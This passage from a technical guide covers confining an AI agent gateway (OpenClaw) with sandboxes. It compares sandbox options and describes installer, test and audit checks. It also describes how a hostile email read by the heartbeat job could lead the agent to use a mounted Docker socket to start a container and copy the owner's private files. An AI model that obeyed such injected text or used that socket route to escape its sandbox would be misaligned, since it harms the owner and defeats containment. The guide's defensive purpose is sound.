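| The gateway's image lacks Docker's command-line program | A warning that the script is skipping sandbox setup | `off`, with no message about the reset |
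| The script can't find Docker's control socket | A warning that the script is skipping sandbox setup | `off`, with no message about the reset |
| Some sandbox settings fail to save | A warning, then a notice that the mode is back to `off` | `off` |
| The file for building the sandbox image is missing | A warning that commands may fail | `non-main`, so confined commands fail closed |

In all four cases, the gateway started before the checks began, and the script ends by printing that the gateway is running. An owner who skims the output could easily mistake this for success. The March code also resets the mode if the owner reruns the script without setting the variable again, for example in a new terminal after an update. It then prints a warning only if the reset fails.

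Running without a sandbox exposes less here than on the bare laptop, because commands run in the gateway's own container, where they can't open the tax folder unless the owner has mounted it. But they can read the model keys and access tokens stored there, and the gateway needs an internet connection to reach its chat services.

An installer with a confined default should instead leave timers and channels off and report which part is missing. The owner could then choose to run a particular job unconfined without changing the default for the others. Failing closed also requires the gateway itself to report the failure, by a route that doesn't depend on the sandbox. Heartbeats are usually silent, so one that can't start its sandbox looks the same as one with nothing to report.

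A run can start without a settings file and still be confined. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the sandbox runtime, a beta program that can confine the whole Claude Code process. If the usual settings file doesn't exist, the runtime starts with no network access and allows writes only to a few built-in folders. If the settings file is invalid, the runtime does not start.

### Giving the gateway control of Docker

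A gateway running in a container can start local Docker sandboxes only if the owner mounts the laptop's Docker socket inside that container. The socket is a special file through which programs send commands to Docker, such as a command to start a container.

Anyone who can use the Docker socket can start a new container with folders from the laptop mounted in it. On Linux, Docker normally runs with administrator rights, so the new container can mount the whole disk. On a Mac, Docker runs in a virtual machine but can usually mount the owner's home folder. OpenClaw's ban on mounting credential folders doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the mounts that OpenClaw requests.

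OpenClaw's setup script makes the Docker socket more dangerous by choosing `non-main`, which leaves the main session outside the sandbox. The script installs Docker's command-line program in the gateway's image and gives the gateway's user access to the socket, so commands from the main session can use both. The heartbeat runs in the main session by default, so a hostile email could get the agent to start a container and copy the tax folder. Before the owner enabled the sandbox, the same command could have escaped the gateway's container only through a separate flaw or a mounted folder.

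Mode `all` keeps the agent's ordinary commands away from the socket. Plugins, command jobs and commands in elevated mode still run beside the socket, so containment also depends on the owner trusting that code.

An early version of the script mounted the socket at startup, which left the laptop's Docker exposed even when sandbox setup later failed. The developers changed it to mount the socket only after the checks pass. If the settings then fail to save, the script recreates the gateway without the socket.

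Docker can also run without administrator rights, and its socket then gives only the access of the account that runs Docker. That helps little if the account is the owner's. OpenClaw's *Podman* (2026) describes a better arrangement, which runs the gateway in a container under a dedicated `openclaw` user and requires administrator rights only once, for setup. A gateway on Linux can also run outside a container under its own account, but if the owner adds that account to the group that controls Docker, it can mount the owner's files.

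Folder paths also commonly cause trouble. When the gateway requests a sandbox, the laptop's Docker looks up the workspace path on the laptop, but the gateway looks up the same path inside its own container. OpenClaw therefore requires the workspace folder to have the same path in both places. If the paths differ, the gateway gets a permission error when it writes its heartbeat files.

### Comparing kinds of sandbox

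A confined default doesn't have to use local containers. The alternatives differ in where they run and in what they leave outside the boundary.

| Option | Platforms | Set-up and cost | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local container | Systems that run Docker or Podman | Install the runtime and build an image; usually free for personal use | Mounted folders, the shared kernel, and the gateway outside the sandbox |
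| Claude Code's command sandbox | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | Nothing extra on macOS, two packages on Linux; no extra product to buy | File tools, hooks and MCP servers outside the sandbox |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | A package and a settings file; no container software needed | Any folder or address the user allows |
| Separate user account | Most desktop systems | Create the account and move the agent there; free | The network and any files shared with that account |
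| Separate machine or virtual machine | Almost any | Install everything again; may need hardware or hosting | Whatever the owner copies or connects to it |
| NVIDIA's NemoClaw with OpenShell | Needs a Linux kernel | Set the folder rules when creating the sandbox; cost depends on the host machine | Writable folders and connected accounts |
| Provider-hosted run | Any device that can reach the service | Little to install; subscription or usage charges | Keys and data given to the provider |

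As of November 2026, Claude Code's command sandbox didn't support native Windows. Anthropic tells Windows users to run it inside WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows, or to use a container or virtual machine. A product that relied on this sandbox for its confined default would have to require WSL2 or refuse unattended runs on Windows.

The same sandbox can also protect files differently on different operating systems. On macOS, Anthropic's runtime checks its built-in write bans each time a program writes a file. On Linux, it prepares the list of banned files at launch, so the list doesn't cover a code repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic tells Linux users to review anything an unattended run created.

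Some Ubuntu machines stop ordinary programs from creating the kind of isolated environment that Codex's own sandbox needs, so Codex fails before it runs a command. OpenClaw recommends making an exception for its own service rather than lifting the restriction for every program on the machine.

OpenShell creates and manages sandboxes. OpenClaw can use it to run the agent's tools in a sandbox while the gateway stays outside, whereas NemoClaw runs OpenClaw itself inside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), NemoClaw makes important system folders read-only and lets the agent write only to `/sandbox`, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`, which discards whatever is written to it. The agent can't change these rules while it runs.

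When OpenClaw uses OpenShell to run tools, it by default copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and back to the laptop afterwards, so changes a misled agent makes to those files reach the laptop. The alternative `remote` mode copies the workspace once and leaves later changes in the sandbox. If the owner then edits the client list on the laptop, the sandbox copy will be out of date.

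Cisco's *defenseclaw sandbox* documents another way to run OpenClaw with OpenShell, through DefenseClaw. This mode is experimental and works only on Linux. On a Mac or Windows computer, it fails closed with an error, and Cisco's *setup sandbox* recommends the normal installation instead. An owner who follows that advice continues without this sandbox.

Virtual machines provide stronger separation than containers because each virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker offers a version for agents called Docker Sandboxes. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with a private copy of Docker inside, so an agent can start containers without access to the laptop's Docker socket. Anthropic describes the product as free, but Docker charges for central controls over a whole organisation. The sandbox also depends on a Docker login. When the login expires, Docker prompts an interactive user to sign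 in again, but a script needs a separate login command, so an expired login could stop an overnight job.

Running the agent on a hosted server keeps it off the owner's laptop, but the setup may need changes to run scheduled jobs. The sample code in E2B's *openclaw gateway* starts OpenClaw on E2B's servers with a one-hour timeout. If that timeout stops the gateway at midnight, its scheduler can't start a job at 7 a.m. The owner would need a longer timeout or an external timer that starts the gateway before the job is due.

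For the laptop, a separate user account is the easiest useful step. It keeps the agent out of the tax folder without the owner having to set up an image or a container, as long as the folder's permissions exclude other accounts. A sandbox is still worthwhile for limiting network access and separating jobs from each other. A separate machine makes sense if the owner would otherwise leave the laptop on all night, but it helps less if the owner signs it in to every personal account. In every case, the agent still sends the mail it reads to the model provider unless the model runs locally.

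### Testing before the first timer

An installer can check the sandbox before anything is able to start a run unattended. OpenClaw creates new jobs already enabled, so the job has to stay disabled during the test:

```
enable(job):
    keep the job disabled
    start a sandbox with the job's limits
        if it fails: name the missing part and stop
    run the job's task once on test data
        if it fails: list what it lacked and stop
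    try to read a dummy file in the owner's documents
    try to contact an address the job doesn't need
    try to print a dummy variable set for the gateway
        if any attempt succeeds: stop
    shut down the sandbox runtime and try a harmless command
        if the command runs anyway: stop
    restart the runtime and enable the job
```

The middle three attempts should fail. They matter because a job can produce a perfect summary without a sandbox. Anthropic similarly warns that its runtime can start normally without loading the user's settings.

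The installer should use fixed commands for these attempts. If it asks the model to read the dummy file and the model declines, the test shows only that the model was cautious that time. An owner who tests through chat should look in the transcript for a command that ran and returned an error.

Shutting down the container runtime tests whether jobs run on the host when the sandbox is unavailable. On the laptop, the owner would quit Docker and let the scheduler start a test job. The job should produce an error and an alert, and no command should run on the host. Chat channels need a separate test from an approved account, because direct messages and scheduled jobs can use different sessions with different sandbox settings.

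### Detecting later changes

A sandbox that passed its checks at installation can stop protecting a job after an update, a new mount or a rerun of the setup script. OpenClaw recommends running `openclaw security audit` after each configuration change. Among other things, the audit reports Docker sandbox settings that have no effect because the mode is `off`, and commands set to run in the sandbox by default when no sandbox is on. Each finding has a fixed identifier, so a monitoring program can alert the owner to new findings.

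The audit may miss the setup script's reset if the owner never added any Docker settings, since mode `off` without them is OpenClaw's normal state. A more reliable check would compare the output of `openclaw sandbox explain` for each agent with an expected mode saved where the agent can't edit it.

The audit's `--fix` option restricts open group chats, turns log redaction back on, and tightens file permissions, but it doesn't turn on the sandbox. An owner who sees it finish successfully may still have unconfined jobs.

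Configuration checks can also miss an old container that is still running. OpenSkyNet's copy of OpenClaw's sandbox documentation says that existing containers keep their old settings, and that an agent in regular use can keep one indefinitely. The copied Docker guide says that old containers are replaced automatically unless they were used within about the last five minutes. Owners can avoid relying on either account by running `openclaw sandbox recreate` after a change and then repeating the dummy-file and network tests. With a remote sandbox, they should first save any results they need, because recreating it can delete the only current copy of its workspace.

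The owner should also rebuild the image from time to time, because the laptop's security updates don't apply to programs inside the image.

### Moving existing jobs

It is better to move existing jobs one at a time than to risk breaking several overnight. Jobs that read outside text, such as the mail summary and the heartbeat, should move first.

For each job, the owner lists the programs, folders, network addresses and credentials it needs. A log of what the job used over two weeks can help, but it shouldn't become the new permissions automatically. If the job had already followed instructions in a hostile email, the log would include the attacker's commands. The log would also miss a folder that the job needs only for a quarterly report.

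The owner can then test a confined copy beside the original. Both copies of the mail summary job can safely read the same inbox. But if a job pays invoices or replies to customers, two copies could do the work twice, so the test copy should write its proposed actions to a file instead of carrying them out.

Some jobs will still need access to the host. OpenClaw's sandbox settings are per agent, so the owner can give such a job a separate agent with the sandbox off and only the tools it needs. The other jobs stay confined.

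A developer who changes the default for an existing product has a harder choice, because the default is supposed to protect owners who ignore the change. Those owners gain nothing if old jobs keep their full access, but confining old jobs immediately will make some fail while nobody is there to fix them. The developer could confine new jobs at once, give each old job a deadline, and warn its owner beforehand. Any old job the owner hasn't reviewed by the deadline would have to run in the sandbox or stop.

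After moving the mail summary, the owner should revoke the old mail password and remove it from the gateway's environment file. Otherwise an unconfined command in the owner's chat could still use the old password, even though the new job has a read-only login.
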